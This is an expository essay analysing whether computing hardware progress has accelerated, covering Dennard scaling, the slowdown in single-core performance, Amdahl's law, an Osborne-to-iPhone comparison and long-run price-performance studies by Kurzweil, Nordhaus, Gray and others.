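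Process names such as "2 nm" no longer measure any part of a transistor. Until the mid-1990s, the name gave the length of the gate, which was about half the distance between neighbouring wires. Then chipmakers shortened gates faster than everything else. Samuel K. Moore, in *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020), points out that the "130 nm" process had gates of 70 nm. By 2011, gates were longer than the name implied, and Intel's "22 nm" transistors had gates of 26 nm and fins 8 nm wide.

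The distances from one gate to the next and from one wire to the next are better guides to transistor size than process names, since their product approximates the smallest area a transistor can occupy. Samuel Moore gives 48 nm and 36 nm for a "5 nm" process. The chip industry's 2021 roadmap projected 45 nm and 20 nm for the "2 nm" generation. The product falls from 1,728 to 900 square nanometres, so density roughly doubles, whereas the names taken literally would imply a sixfold increase.

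### One generation of Dennard scaling

In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues published a recipe for shrinking a transistor. It starts from the power that a transistor uses when it switches:

P = C × V² × f

Here C is the capacitance (the charge the transistor stores per volt), V the supply voltage, and f the frequency (clock cycles per second). In each generation, engineers multiply every dimension and the voltage by 0.7. The capacitance falls by the same factor. The transistor also switches in 0.7 of the time, so the frequency can rise by 1/0.7, or about 43%. The power per transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49 of its previous value. Each transistor also takes up half the area, so a chip of the same size can run twice as many transistors at the higher frequency on the same power.

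The table compares this with two cases in which the voltage stays where it is. All figures are multiples of the previous generation's values.

| Quantity | Dennard scaling | Voltage constant | Voltage and frequency constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and width | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1 |
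| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2.04 | 1.43 |

Kurzweil's example of a chip whose computing power quadruples in 24 months assumes that transistors double in both number and speed. Under Dennard scaling, which required voltage to keep falling, frequency rose by a factor of only 1.43 as the number of transistors doubled. Computing power therefore grew by a factor of at most 2.9 in 24 months, which is a doubling about every 16 months.

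### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor is an imperfect switch, and a little current leaks through when it is off. The amount depends on the threshold voltage, which is the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on. Lowering the supply voltage without losing speed requires lowering the threshold too, but leakage rises exponentially as the threshold falls. At room temperature, each 60-millivolt reduction in the threshold multiplies leakage by up to ten. Lowering the threshold from 0.40 to 0.28 volts, one step of Dennard's recipe, therefore multiplies leakage by up to 100. In real transistors the increase is below this maximum, but usually still more than tenfold.

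For decades, leakage was such a small part of a chip's power that engineers could keep lowering the transistors' threshold voltage, and the supply voltage with it. By the mid-2000s leakage had become a substantial part, and they had to hold both voltages nearly constant. If they had kept raising the frequency as before, the power per unit of area would have doubled with every generation. Even at a fixed frequency, it rises by 43% per generation if all the transistors are busy, so part of a modern chip often has to stay idle or run slowly to keep the rest cool.

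Designers had also been raising clock frequency well beyond what shrinking alone allowed. The economist Neil Thompson (2020) cites a 25 MHz processor from 1985 and a 3 GHz one from 2002, a 120-fold increase. Seventeen years of Dennard scaling, at two years per generation, would give about a 21-fold increase. Much of the rest came from dividing each instruction into shorter steps, which allowed a faster clock but used more power. An appendix to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) shows that power per chip rose exponentially for years before levelling off. Under strict Dennard scaling, it would have stayed constant for a chip of fixed size. Some of the rapid growth in frequency in the 1990s therefore depended on a rise in power that could not continue.

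### From 52% a year to 4%

The best-known record of processor speed comes from the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson. It tracks each year's highest score on SPECint, a standard set of test programs, run on a single core (Hennessy 2020, slides). A core is the part of a chip that carries out a program's instructions. Hennessy and Patterson put growth at 52% a year from 1986 to 2003. Thompson shows the same rate for 1994 to 2003 and gives the later figures in the table.

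| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6.1 years |
| 2015–2018 | 4% | 18 years |

Single-core performance grew by an average of between 8 and 9% a year over the last two periods combined. From 2003 to 2018, it rose about ninefold. At the old rate, it would have risen more than 500-fold.

A separate analysis, Preshing's *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012), supports the timing. It found a 28-fold gain from 1996 to 2004, which also works out to 52% a year, followed by 21% a year up to 2012. Its figures also show that the later gains came from doing more work per clock cycle. An Intel processor from 2006 ran at 1.87 GHz, compared with 3.2 GHz for a Pentium 4 from 2004, but scored about 40% higher because it did 2.4 times as much work per cycle. Better design could make up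 for some of the lost growth in frequency, but it could not sustain the former rate of improvement for long.

The gains manufacturers have claimed for new processes since 2018 give a rough idea of how much shrinking still adds to speed. Taiwan News reports that TSMC's N2 process makes circuits 10 to 15% faster than N3E at the same power. A step under Dennard scaling gave about 40%. If a step now takes two years, the gain is 5 to 7% a year. Finished processors may improve by more than this, because designers can also get more work out of each cycle, but these figures don't suggest a return to the growth of the 1990s.

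By this measure, the growth rate fell while transistor counts were still rising exponentially, the opposite of what we would expect if hardware progress were accelerating. But Kurzweil's claim is about all the computation a dollar buys, and a chip with many cores can do far more in total than its fastest core can alone.

### More cores and Amdahl's law

Chipmakers responded to the power limit by putting several cores on a chip, each running at a moderate frequency. The National Research Council concluded that, in some applications only, such chips can do more total work than a single fast core using the same power. According to Thompson, a processor would have reached about 270 GHz by 2018 if frequency had kept rising as it did from 1985 to 2002. The actual chip had six cores at 4 GHz. Even if every core were always busy, their combined frequency would be 24 GHz, less than a tenth of the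 projected figure.

Usually not every core is busy, because parts of a program have to wait for the results of other parts. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect. If a share α of the running time can be divided among k cores, the speedup S is

S = 1 / ((1 − α) + α/k).

Suppose a program takes 100 minutes on one core, and 90 of those minutes are work that can be divided among cores. With 10 cores, the program takes 10 + 9 = 19 minutes, a speedup of 5.3. With 100 cores, it takes 10.9 minutes, a speedup of 9.2. Adding more cores can never bring the time below 10 minutes.

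Real programs do worse, because cores also spend time exchanging data and some finish before others. Végh (2017), in *How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers*, gives a small example in which three quarters of the work can run in parallel. Three cores should double the speed, but uneven pieces and coordination time reduce the speedup to 1.4 times.

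Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same size, though. People who get more cores often take on larger tasks, such as rendering sharper images or running bigger simulations, and the part that can be divided among cores usually grows faster than the rest. Graphics and AI training consist mostly of calculations that can run side by side, so they have gained much more from parallel chips than a long calculation in which each step depends on the last.

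### Specialised, joined and stacked chips

A circuit built for one kind of calculation can skip much of the work that a general-purpose processor does to fetch and interpret instructions. In favourable cases it uses a fiftieth of the energy or less. Specialised circuits made less commercial sense while general-purpose processors improved quickly, because customers could wait for the next model. Thompson estimates how many specialised chips a company has to sell before the design pays off. For a chip twice as fast as a general-purpose one, the number falls from 1,000,000 to 81,000 when annual improvement in general-purpose processors slows from 48% to 8%. For a chip 100 times as fast, it falls from 83,000 to 15,000. The spread of specialised chips is thus partly a result of the slowdown, and each of them speeds up only certain programs.

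Many manufacturers get around a limit on chip size by connecting several smaller chips inside one package, often with memory next to the processor. One EUV exposure covers at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres. Chips have grown a great deal since the Intel 4004, and Nvidia's GB202, at about 750 square millimetres, already fills 87% of that area. The newest EUV machines tighten the limit because they cover only half the area at once. Tom's Hardware's *Intel surpasses one million High-NA EUV wafers processed* (2026) reports that printing a large chip in two matched halves cuts a machine's output from 175 wafers an hour to 125.

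Chipmakers can also stack chips, or eventually build layers of transistors on top of one another. Samuel Moore writes that a second layer might nearly double the density, but the heat needed to make the upper layer can damage the lower one. Intel, Samsung and TSMC have all demonstrated stacked pairs of transistors. Stacking does not easily sustain exponential growth, however, because after two layers the next doubling takes four and the one after that takes eight, and all the layers have to shed their heat through the same surface.

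### How much smaller, and on how little energy?

The spacing of atoms is the most obvious limit. A silicon crystal repeats about every 0.54 nm, so the 8 nm fins of 2011 were only about 15 repeats wide. When the source and drain are a few nanometres apart, electrons can also tunnel through the channel, a quantum effect that weakens the gate's control whatever the gate's shape.

Lithography may limit how far wires can shrink before the size of atoms does. The newest EUV machines can print features of 8 nm, which allows lines to repeat every 16 nm, only a fifth closer than the 20 nm projected for the "2 nm" generation. Lowering k₁ to its minimum of 0.25 would shrink features to about 6 nm. Splitting patterns over several exposures could shrink them further but would cost more. Paolo Gargini, who leads the industry's roadmap, told Samuel Moore in 2020 that he expected lithography to reach its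 limit around 2029, after which stacking would be the only way to raise density.

The same leakage that ended Dennard scaling also limits how low the supply voltage can go. In the mid-2000s chips ran at about 1.2 volts. Seven more generations of scaling would have brought them to 0.1 volts. At room temperature, a 0.1-volt swing could change a conventional transistor's current by a factor of at most about 46, which is far too little to tell on from off reliably across billions of transistors.

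Thermodynamics sets a much lower limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Charging a capacitance of 0.1 femtofarads, a plausible value for a very small transistor, to 0.7 volts takes CV² = 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. That is about 17,000 times Landauer's limit, so the energy could halve about 14 times before reaching it. Conventional circuits must stop short of the limit, because a signal with energy close to it would be lost in random thermal noise.

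A growing share of the energy goes into moving data. Sending one bit one millimetre takes 0.1 picojoules, by a typical estimate for older chips. That is about 2,000 times the energy needed to charge the small transistor in this example. Smaller transistors do little to reduce the energy used to move data, but placing memory on top of the processor shortens the distance the data travels.

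## What does comparing an early portable computer with a smartphone show?

Popular accounts of Moore's law often compare the Osborne Executive, a portable computer from 1983, with Apple's first iPhone, from 2007. In the usual version, the computer weighs about 100 times as much as the phone, takes up nearly 500 times the space, costs about ten times as much after adjusting for inflation and runs at 1/103 of the clock rate. These figures are roughly right, but only some of them have much to do with the number of transistors on a chip.

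The Osborne Computer Corporation released the Executive, a portable computer, in April 1983 for $2,495. It had a carrying handle, but it weighed 28 pounds and needed a wall socket. It closed into a case of 52 by 33 by 23 cm. It had a Zilog Z80A processor running at 4 MHz, 124 KB of memory and two floppy-disk drives that held 160 KB each. The amber 7-inch screen showed 24 lines of 80 characters.

Apple did not publish the iPhone's clock rate or memory. According to EveryMac's *Apple iPhone (Original/1st Gen/EDGE) 4, 8, 16 GB Specs*, outsiders worked out the usual figures of 412 MHz and 128 MB by analysing the phone's software. Low End Mac's *Original Apple iPhone* gives the same figures and adds that the chip was a 620 MHz model, which Apple ran at the lower rate, presumably to save battery power. The 8 GB version went on sale on 29 June 2007 for $599. Carleton University's *Apple iPhone (Original)*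 lists the phone's weight as 135 grams and its dimensions as 115 by 61 by 11.6 mm.

### From ratios to doubling times

If a quantity grows by a factor of R over t years, its average doubling time is t / log₂ R. The two launches are 24.2 years apart, so the doubling time for clock rate is 24.2 / log₂ 103 = 24.2 / 6.69, or 3.6 years. For weight, volume and price, the last column gives the halving time. US consumer prices slightly more than doubled over the period, so the Executive's price was about $5,200 in 2007 dollars.

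| Measure | Osborne Executive (1983) | iPhone (2007) | Ratio | Doubling or halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 12.7 kg | 135 g | 94 | 3.7 years |
| Volume | 39.3 litres | 0.081 litres | 480 | 2.7 years |
| Price in 2007 dollars | about $5,200 | $599 | 8.7 | 7.8 years |
| Clock rate | 4 MHz | 412 MHz | 103 | 3.6 years |
| Memory | 124 KB | 128 MB | 1,060 | 2.4 years |
| Storage | 320 KB | 8 GB | 25,000 | 1.7 years |

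Only storage grew faster than the two-year doubling of Moore's law, and this ratio slightly overstates the growth because the Executive's owner could always put in another disk.

The price ratio is the least reliable. Apple cut the iPhone's price to $399 within ten weeks, which would raise the ratio from 8.7 to 13. But the ratio would be lower if it accounted for the two-year AT&T contract that buyers in the United States had to sign, or for the software that came with the Executive. That software included a word processor and a spreadsheet, and would have cost more than $2,495 if bought separately. Statisticians try to account for such differences with quality-adjusted price indexes, which count an improvement in a product as a fall in price.

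### Clock rate and useful speed

Clock rate, the most quoted number in this comparison, understates the gain in speed because the two processors do very different amounts of work per cycle. The Z80 needs at least four cycles for any instruction, so at 4 MHz it carries out at most a million instructions a second. Carleton University rates the iPhone at about 247 million. By this measure the phone is at least 247 times as fast.

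The two processors' instructions also differ in how much work they do. The Z80 does arithmetic on 8 or at most 16 bits at a time, whereas the iPhone's ARM processor works on 32. To add two 32-bit numbers already in its registers (the small stores inside the processor), the Z80 first adds the lower halves, which takes 11 cycles, and then the upper halves with the carry, which takes another 15. Switching between registers adds a few more. The ARM processor does the addition in one cycle, so the phone can do at least 26 × 103, or about 2,700, times as many such additions per second. The gap is wider for multiplication, because the Z80 has no multiply instruction and a program has to build the product from repeated shifts and additions.

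A ratio of 247 means a doubling every 3.0 years, and a ratio of 2,700 means a doubling every 2.1 years. The right figure depends on the program. A word processor mostly moves 8-bit characters and gains little from 32-bit arithmetic, while a spreadsheet gains a lot. No standard benchmark covers both machines, so a range of two to three years is about as precise as the estimate can be. That is close to the doubling time for transistor counts and considerably shorter than the 3.6 years implied by clock rate.

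### The test needs a third device

None of these numbers says anything about acceleration. Two devices give one average growth rate, and any number of histories fit it. Memory could have doubled every 2.4 years throughout, or crept upward until 1995 and then shot up, or done the reverse, and the ratio between the Executive and the iPhone would be about 1,060 in every case. To detect a change in the rate one has to compare two rates, which takes at least three dates. With values x₁, x₂ and x₃ in the years t₁, t₂ and t₃, growth has accelerated if

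log₂(x₃/x₂) / (t₃ − t₂) > log₂(x₂/x₁) / (t₂ − t₁),

that is, if the number of doublings per year was higher in the second period than in the first.

A current phone can supply the third point. Apple (2026) announced the iPhone 18 Pro on 9 September 2026 and released it nine days later, 19.2 years after the first iPhone. It weighs 211 grams and has at least 256 GB of storage, according to Apple's *iPhone 18 Pro Technical Specifications*. iFixit's *iPhone 18 Pro* gives its dimensions as 150.0 by 71.9 by 8.75 mm, excluding the camera bump. PhoneArena's *Apple iPhone 18 Pro* lists 12 GB of memory and a price of $1,199 for the 256 GB version. The clock rate of 4.93 GHz is an unofficial figure from 91mobiles' *Apple iPhone 18 Pro 2TB Specifications*.

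The last column of the table shows what each measure would have been in September 2026 if it had kept changing at its 1983–2007 average rate.

| Measure | iPhone 18 Pro (2026) | Change since 2007 | Doubling or halving time, 1983–2007 | Doubling time, 2007–2026 | 2026 value at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | 4.93 GHz | 12-fold | 3.6 years | 5.4 years | 16 GHz |
| Memory | 12 GB | 96-fold | 2.4 years | 2.9 years | 31 GB |
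| Storage | 256 GB | 32-fold | 1.7 years | 3.8 years | 25,000 GB |
| Weight | 211 g | 56% heavier | 3.7 years | no fall | 4 g |
| Volume | 0.094 litres | 16% larger | 2.7 years | no fall | 0.0006 litres |
| Price after inflation | $1,199 | about 25% higher | 7.8 years | no fall | about $170 |

All six measures did worse in the second period. Weight and volume did so because of what buyers wanted, not because the technology was failing. A four-gram phone would be too small to hold and read comfortably, and once a computer fitted in a pocket, buyers preferred a larger screen to a smaller case. The rise in price is also partly a choice, since Apple sells cheaper phones.

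Clock rate, memory and storage are better evidence because more of each is still worth having. All three grew more slowly after 2007, and choosing other devices does not easily reverse this. The most expensive iPhone 18 Pro has 2 TB of storage, 250 times as much as the 2007 phone, but even that is a doubling every 2.4 years, compared with every 1.7 years before 2007. Memory growth slowed less, and the 2026 shortage of memory chips may have held the latest figure down. But if the comparison starts with the Osborne Vixen of November 1984, which had 64 KB of memory, the earlier doubling time falls from 2.4 to 2.1 years and the later slowdown is larger. The 2026 phone also costs more, so growth per dollar slowed by more than the table suggests.

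Useful speed is the exception. TechRadar's *Next-gen iPhone CPU could be 500x more powerful* reports that PC Watch, a Japanese technology site, used the benchmark program Geekbench to compare phones and found that the iPhone's processor became 384.9 times faster between 2007 and the iPhone 16 of 2024. That is about 40% a year, or a doubling every two years. The iPhone 18 Pro's clock rate is only 12 times that of the first iPhone, so other improvements, mainly more work per cycle and additional cores, must account for a factor of at least 32.

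The two estimates are not comparable enough to show even a slight acceleration, although the estimated doubling time is two to three years for the earlier period and two years for the later one. The earlier estimate is based on instruction counts and the later one on a benchmark. The first iPhone also can't run recent versions of Geekbench, so comparing it with a modern phone requires linking scores from several versions.

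Another, simpler explanation for the rapid gain is that phones in 2007 were far behind other computers. Desktop processors had reached 3 GHz five years earlier, and Apple was running a modest chip below its rated speed. Over the following years, phone designers could adopt what desktops already had, including higher clock rates, several instructions per cycle and multiple cores. Catching up in this way allowed phones to improve by 40% a year even while the yearly gain of the fastest single cores fell from 23% before 2011 to an average of less than 10% between 2011 and 2018.

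### Screens, batteries and networks

Smaller transistors explain less of the fall in weight, from 28 pounds to 135 grams, than one might expect, because chips made up very little of the Executive's weight. Most of it was the case, the glass picture tube, the disk drives and the power supply. On the first iPhone, a flat liquid-crystal display replaced the tube, and a touchscreen replaced the keyboard. The two screens have the same number of dots, 153,600. The Executive drew 80 by 24 characters on a grid of 8 by 10 dots each, or 640 by 240 in all, while the iPhone had 320 by 480 pixels and could show each one in colour.

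Smaller transistors allowed the disk drives to be replaced by flash memory, which stores data in transistors on a chip. The 25,000-fold gain in storage therefore came mostly from the same technology as the gains in memory and speed.

They also made it possible to run a computer on a small battery. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, found that the number of computations per joule doubled about every 1.57 years until 2000 and about every 2.6 years afterwards. At those rates, it doubled about 13 times from 1983 to 2007, a gain of roughly ten-thousandfold. The iPhone's 1,400 mAh battery stores about 5 watt-hours. The Osborne 1, the Executive's predecessor, drew up to 37 watts, and at that power the same battery would have run it for about eight minutes.

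Batteries themselves improve slowly. PhoneArena's *CPU on the current iPhone line performs 385 times better* lists the iPhone 16 Pro Max's battery capacity as 4,685 mAh, 3.3 times that of the first iPhone. Capacity has therefore doubled about every ten years, partly because larger phones hold larger batteries. Apple claims up to 36 hours of video playback for the iPhone 18 Pro, up from 33 hours a year earlier. Digital Trends' *The iPhone 18 Pro gets Apple's first 2nm chip* attributes the increase to both a bigger battery and a more efficient chip.

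The Executive could send data through its serial ports at up to 9,600 bits a second with a fast enough modem attached. The first iPhone had Wi-Fi with a nominal top speed of 54 million bits a second, some 5,600 times as fast. Away from Wi-Fi, it depended on AT&T's EDGE network. According to PhoneArena, EDGE was too slow to watch YouTube clearly, and calls went straight to voicemail while the owner was browsing. Better chips help speed up connections because a modem has to do a great deal of calculation, but a faster mobile network also needs masts, cables and radio licences, and a phone is of little use unless its owner has people to call.

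### What software does with the gain

People don't experience all of the added speed, because newer software needs more computing power. In 1995 the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained that software was getting slower more rapidly than hardware was getting faster, an observation now known as Wirth's law. One of his examples was the text editor, which could run in 8,000 bytes of storage around 1970 but needed a hundred times as much by the 1990s.

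If processors double in speed every two years while the number of instructions needed for a task doubles every three, the task speeds up by 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 of a doubling per year, so the time it takes halves only every six years. If the number of instructions also doubles every two years, the user notices no improvement. Taken literally, Wirth's law implies that the user's wait gets longer. The law can't hold in general, since phones now edit video, which the Executive could not have stored, but it describes many everyday programs fairly well.

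Users benefit from some of the extra demand for memory and storage. All models of the iPhone 16 have 8 GB of memory because Apple's AI features need it, according to PhoneArena. Photographs have also grown, from 2 megapixels on the first iPhone to up to 48 on the 18 Pro's main camera. At three bytes per pixel and without compression, 8 GB holds about 1,300 of the old pictures and 256 GB holds about 1,800 of the new ones. Thus 32 times the storage holds only about a third more photographs, though they are much better.

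Theo Claasen, then chief technology officer of Philips Semiconductors, suggested in 1999 that the usefulness of a device grows only with the logarithm of its technical capacity. Each doubling of capacity then adds the same amount of usefulness, so exponential growth in hardware gives users linear gains. This rule of thumb seems plausible for a machine that keeps doing the same job, but it works badly where added capacity makes something possible for the first time. The first iPhone had neither an App Store nor a front camera (Fortune, 2017). Later phones had both, and the change from no front camera to one cannot be expressed as a ratio.

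### The choice of devices

The choice of the Executive also makes the phone look smaller than some other portables would. In the same year, Radio Shack was selling the TRS-80 Model 100, a flat portable that weighed about 1.4 kg. It ran for 20 hours on four AA batteries, according to the Computer History Museum's *The First Wave of Portables*, which describes machines like the Osborne as heavy and expensive but as capable as desktop computers. The iPhone weighs a tenth as much as the Model 100, compared with a ninety-fourth as much as the Executive, so using the Model 100 raises the halving time for weight from 3.7 years to about seven.

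Another comparison gives a similar result for clock rate. Slashdot's *Osborne 1 vs. IPad 2* compares the Osborne 1, the Executive's 1981 predecessor, with a 2011 tablet, and warns that the two can't be compared directly because their processor designs differ. The clock rate rose from 4 MHz to as much as 1 GHz, a 250-fold increase in 30 years, or a doubling every 3.8 years.

Comparing the Executive with the iPhone understates progress in speed and memory, because so much of the gain went into making the device small. Apple's cheapest laptop in mid-2007, a MacBook, had two cores at 2 GHz and 1 GB of memory. From the Executive to that laptop, clock rate doubled every 2.7 years and memory every 1.9, while weight fell by a factor of only about five and a half.

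## Has computing per dollar grown faster over the past century?

The comparison of three portable devices covers only 43 years. Kurzweil bases his claim that hardware growth has sped up on a longer record, which begins before electronics and tracks price-performance, or computing per dollar. How strongly this record supports him depends on the decades before 1945, for which the data are worst, and on the years since 2005, which came after he made the claim.

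### Five technologies on one curve

The chart in Kurzweil's 2001 essay plots the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines from about 1900 to 1998. He sorts them into five technologies. The earliest machines are electromechanical calculators, descendants of the tabulating machines of the 1890 US census. Next are machines from around the Second World War that used relays, which are switches that an electromagnet opens and closes. Later machines used vacuum tubes, then single transistors, then integrated circuits. The points follow a line that bends upward on a logarithmic scale. According to Kurzweil, speed per $1,000 doubled every three years in the early decades, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year around 2000.

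His explanation is the succession of S-curves, in which engineers look harder for a replacement as each technology approaches its limits. This succession can sustain growth, but it does not by itself speed growth up. If each technology raises price-performance by a factor F before it levels off, and the next one takes over after D years, price-performance doubles every D / log₂ F years on average. If F is 1,000 and D is 20 years, it doubles about every two years for as long as new technologies keep coming. The rate rises only if each technology brings a larger improvement than the last or arrives sooner. Five technologies also provide only four changeovers, which is very few to support a general law.

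Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) has an updated chart that starts in 1939 with the Z2, a relay computer built by the German engineer Konrad Zuse, and ends in 2023 with a Google AI chip. Computation per dollar rises about 20 quadrillion-fold (2 × 10¹⁶) over that period, which is 54 doublings in 84 years, or one about every year and a half. The later starting date leaves out most of the slow decades that made the 2001 curve bend. The Google chip also reaches its full speed only on the simple, low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use, so the chart's first and last points measure quite different kinds of calculation.

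### Nordhaus's two centuries

The economist William Nordhaus measured the same quantity with more machines and a more explicit method. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) uses the prices and speeds of 253 devices. It measures speed relative to a person with pencil and paper, who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80.

No single test suits both an adding machine and a personal computer, so Nordhaus joined several measures end to end. For the earliest devices, he used the time an addition takes. For computers from the Second World War to about 1975, he used a formula that combines memory, the length of the numbers a machine handles, and the time it spends on calculation, input and output. For later machines, he used standard test programs. Small errors at each join could add up over a trillionfold change, so he checked the result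 by having a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. Based on those timings, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion times in the joined index.

Nordhaus measured a machine's annual cost instead of its purchase price. He assumed 10% interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year, so a $1,000 computer costs $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour. He then added estimates of operating costs.

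Between hand calculation in 1850 and the computers of 2006, the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion after inflation, or 43 halvings. Relative to wages it fell by a factor of 73 trillion, because wages rose faster than prices. Nearly all of this decline came after the early 1940s. A statistical test for a change in the trend gives 1944 as the most likely date, though it can't distinguish that year from the years around it. An earlier draft, Nordhaus (2002), *The Progress of Computing*, estimates the gain in the century before the war at perhaps a factor of ten.

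Nordhaus recounts a 1946 contest in Tokyo that illustrates how little had changed. A champion abacus user from the Japanese postal ministry competed against the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan and won four of the five events. The abacus user added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the calculator operator needed 120.

The break, which is the largest change in Nordhaus's record, came in the middle of a world war, when armed forces were paying for some of the first electronic computers. The timing doesn't prove that the war caused the change, but it fits poorly with the claim in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), a blog post about the long-run chart, that wars and depressions made no meaningful difference to the long-term trend.

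### Which machines, and at what price?

A chart of price-performance can bend upward just because its maker switches from one kind of machine to another. Nordhaus calculates that IBM's Blue Horizon supercomputer, with a list price of $50 million in 2002, cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a 2004 Dell personal computer, a difference of about five doublings. If price-performance really doubles every two years, a ten-year line drawn from a supercomputer to a personal computer will show ten doublings instead of five, making growth look twice as fast as it was.

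Nordhaus's own sample probably contains a shift of this kind. Between the 1970s and the 1980s, the median machine's speed only doubled and its memory halved, yet the cost of computing fell by more than 90%. Personal computers, which were slower than mainframes but far cheaper, had presumably entered the sample in large numbers. People who switched to them did get more computing for their money, but this switch can happen only once, so it raises the growth rate temporarily without making the underlying technology improve any faster.

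Whether the price is for the processor or the whole computer matters less. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218, while the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. The rest paid for drives, ports, assembly and software. Nordhaus estimates that removing such extras would change the real price decline from 45% to 48% a year over four decades.

Results from different test programs differ by more than that. Nordhaus compared his index with WorldBench, a set of tests for personal computers from the magazine *PC World*. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar doubled every 13 months on his index and every 16 months on WorldBench. Differences of a few months in doubling time between decades may therefore reflect the test rather than the machines.

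### How fast was growth before 1945?

The computer scientist Jim Gray drew a third version of the long curve for his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?* (Gray, 1999). He multiplied operations per second by the number of bits in each operation and divided by the price of a system over three years. He saw three periods, with performance per dollar doubling every seven years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that.

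Gray, though, attributes the yearly doubling to both hardware, which improved by 60% a year, and software, which improved by 40%. Together these give 1.6 × 1.4, or slightly more than a doubling. Hardware alone would have doubled every year and a half. The last increase in the growth rate, when his doubling time fell from 2.3 years to one, would then have been less than half as large.

Gray's series is also not fully independent of the others, since he credits Moravec with part of the data. Still, the accounts differ greatly on the early decades. From 1900 to 1940, Kurzweil's three-year doubling would multiply computing per dollar by about 10,000. Moravec put the gain at 1,000-fold, and Gray's seven-year doubling gives about 50-fold. Nordhaus's pre-1945 trend of 0.6% a year gives less than 1.3-fold, and that trend is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

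The disagreement affects the shape of the whole curve. Kurzweil's figures show growth that was already rapid before the war and then sped up gradually. Nordhaus's show almost no growth until electronic machines arrived, and very fast growth from then on. Both show acceleration, but only Kurzweil's resembles a process that feeds on itself over a century.

Neither version has good data. Nordhaus found speeds for 32 technologies from before 1940, but considers both speed and price reasonably reliable for only 12 of them. Estimates for the same early machine differ by up to a factor of three. Different treatments of labour may also explain part of the gap. A mechanical calculator needs a clerk to operate it, and the clerk's wage stays the same when the machine gets cheaper. Counting operating costs therefore shows less progress before the war than dividing speed by the machine's price.

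Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested for acceleration more formally, using six data series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which reach back to the nineteenth century. In all six, they could reject constant exponential growth at conventional significance levels, but not growth with ever shorter doubling times.

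This is the best statistical support for Kurzweil's claim that the growth rate is rising, and it extends beyond processors. The result rules out a single exponential, but it doesn't establish that the rate kept rising. A series that grew slowly until 1945 and then at a higher, constant rate would also fail a test for one constant rate, and a smooth upward curve would fit it much better than a straight line. The data come from a compilation published in 2006, too early to include much of the later slowdown. Nagy and colleagues conclude that their findings raise doubts about whether past trends can continue.

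### The record since 2000

Energy efficiency offers a check that requires no price index, because a joule in 1950 is the same as a joule today. Koomey found that computations per joule grew at a roughly constant rate for half a century, from the vacuum-tube computers of the 1940s through transistors and chips, a trend now known as Koomey's law. Growth slowed around 2000, from about 83-fold per decade to 14-fold. The end of Dennard scaling in the mid-2000s accounts for at least part of the slowdown.

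Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to measuring cost through 2022. They matched the launch prices of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, with scores on the SPEC test programs. SPEC "speed" scores measure how quickly a computer finishes one task, while "rate" scores measure how many tasks it completes in a given time, so extra cores raise the score. Each kind of score has one version for whole numbers and another for floating-point numbers, which most scientific calculations use.

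Averaged over the four scores, the cost of computation halved every 1.5 years from 2000 to 2005, every 3.4 years from 2005 to 2015, and every 21 years from 2015 to 2022. (The authors print their rates in base-10 logarithms. Their "19.5%" a year for 2000–2005 is an actual fall of 36%, and one cannot compare it directly with Nordhaus's percentages, which use natural logarithms.)

The 21-year figure exaggerates the slowdown because it depends on a single score, floating-point speed, by which computing became more expensive after 2015. The average of the other three scores gives a halving time of about eight years. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users may have raised the prices of chips that do well on floating-point work, and that pandemic shortages may have raised them further.

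Adding more cores to CPUs did not keep computing per dollar growing at its earlier rate as single-core progress slowed. On the two "rate" scores, which count every core, the halving time was about 1.2 years in 2000–2005, nearly three years in 2005–2015, and six to seven years after that.

Coyle and Hampton conclude that the fall in the cost of computing has slowed since the mid-2010s, "but not earlier". But in their own estimates for CPUs, the rate of decline roughly halved after 2005. Performance on the "rate" scores, before dividing by price, did keep growing at its earlier pace until about 2015. Coyle and Hampton also include GPUs, whose cost per calculation fell faster, and cloud computing, in which customers rent time on a provider's machines. The quality-adjusted price of renting two popular types of Amazon server in Britain fell most steeply around the end of 2013, when a competitor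 entered the market, and more slowly from the mid-2010s. Competition can therefore cause a sudden drop in the price of computing without a sudden advance in chips.

SPEC scores come mostly from high-end servers, so these results may not hold for laptops or phones. But the results agree with the energy data on the direction and rough timing of the change.

### Did official statistics exaggerate the slowdown?

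Government statisticians estimate quality-adjusted computer prices to work out how much of a change in spending is inflation. In the US national accounts, these prices for computers and related equipment fell by an average of 16% a year from 1959 to 2009. The decline quickened to 23% a year in 1995–1999 and slowed to 2% a year in 2010–2013. A price that falls by 16% a year halves in four years, while one that falls by 2% a year takes 34 years.

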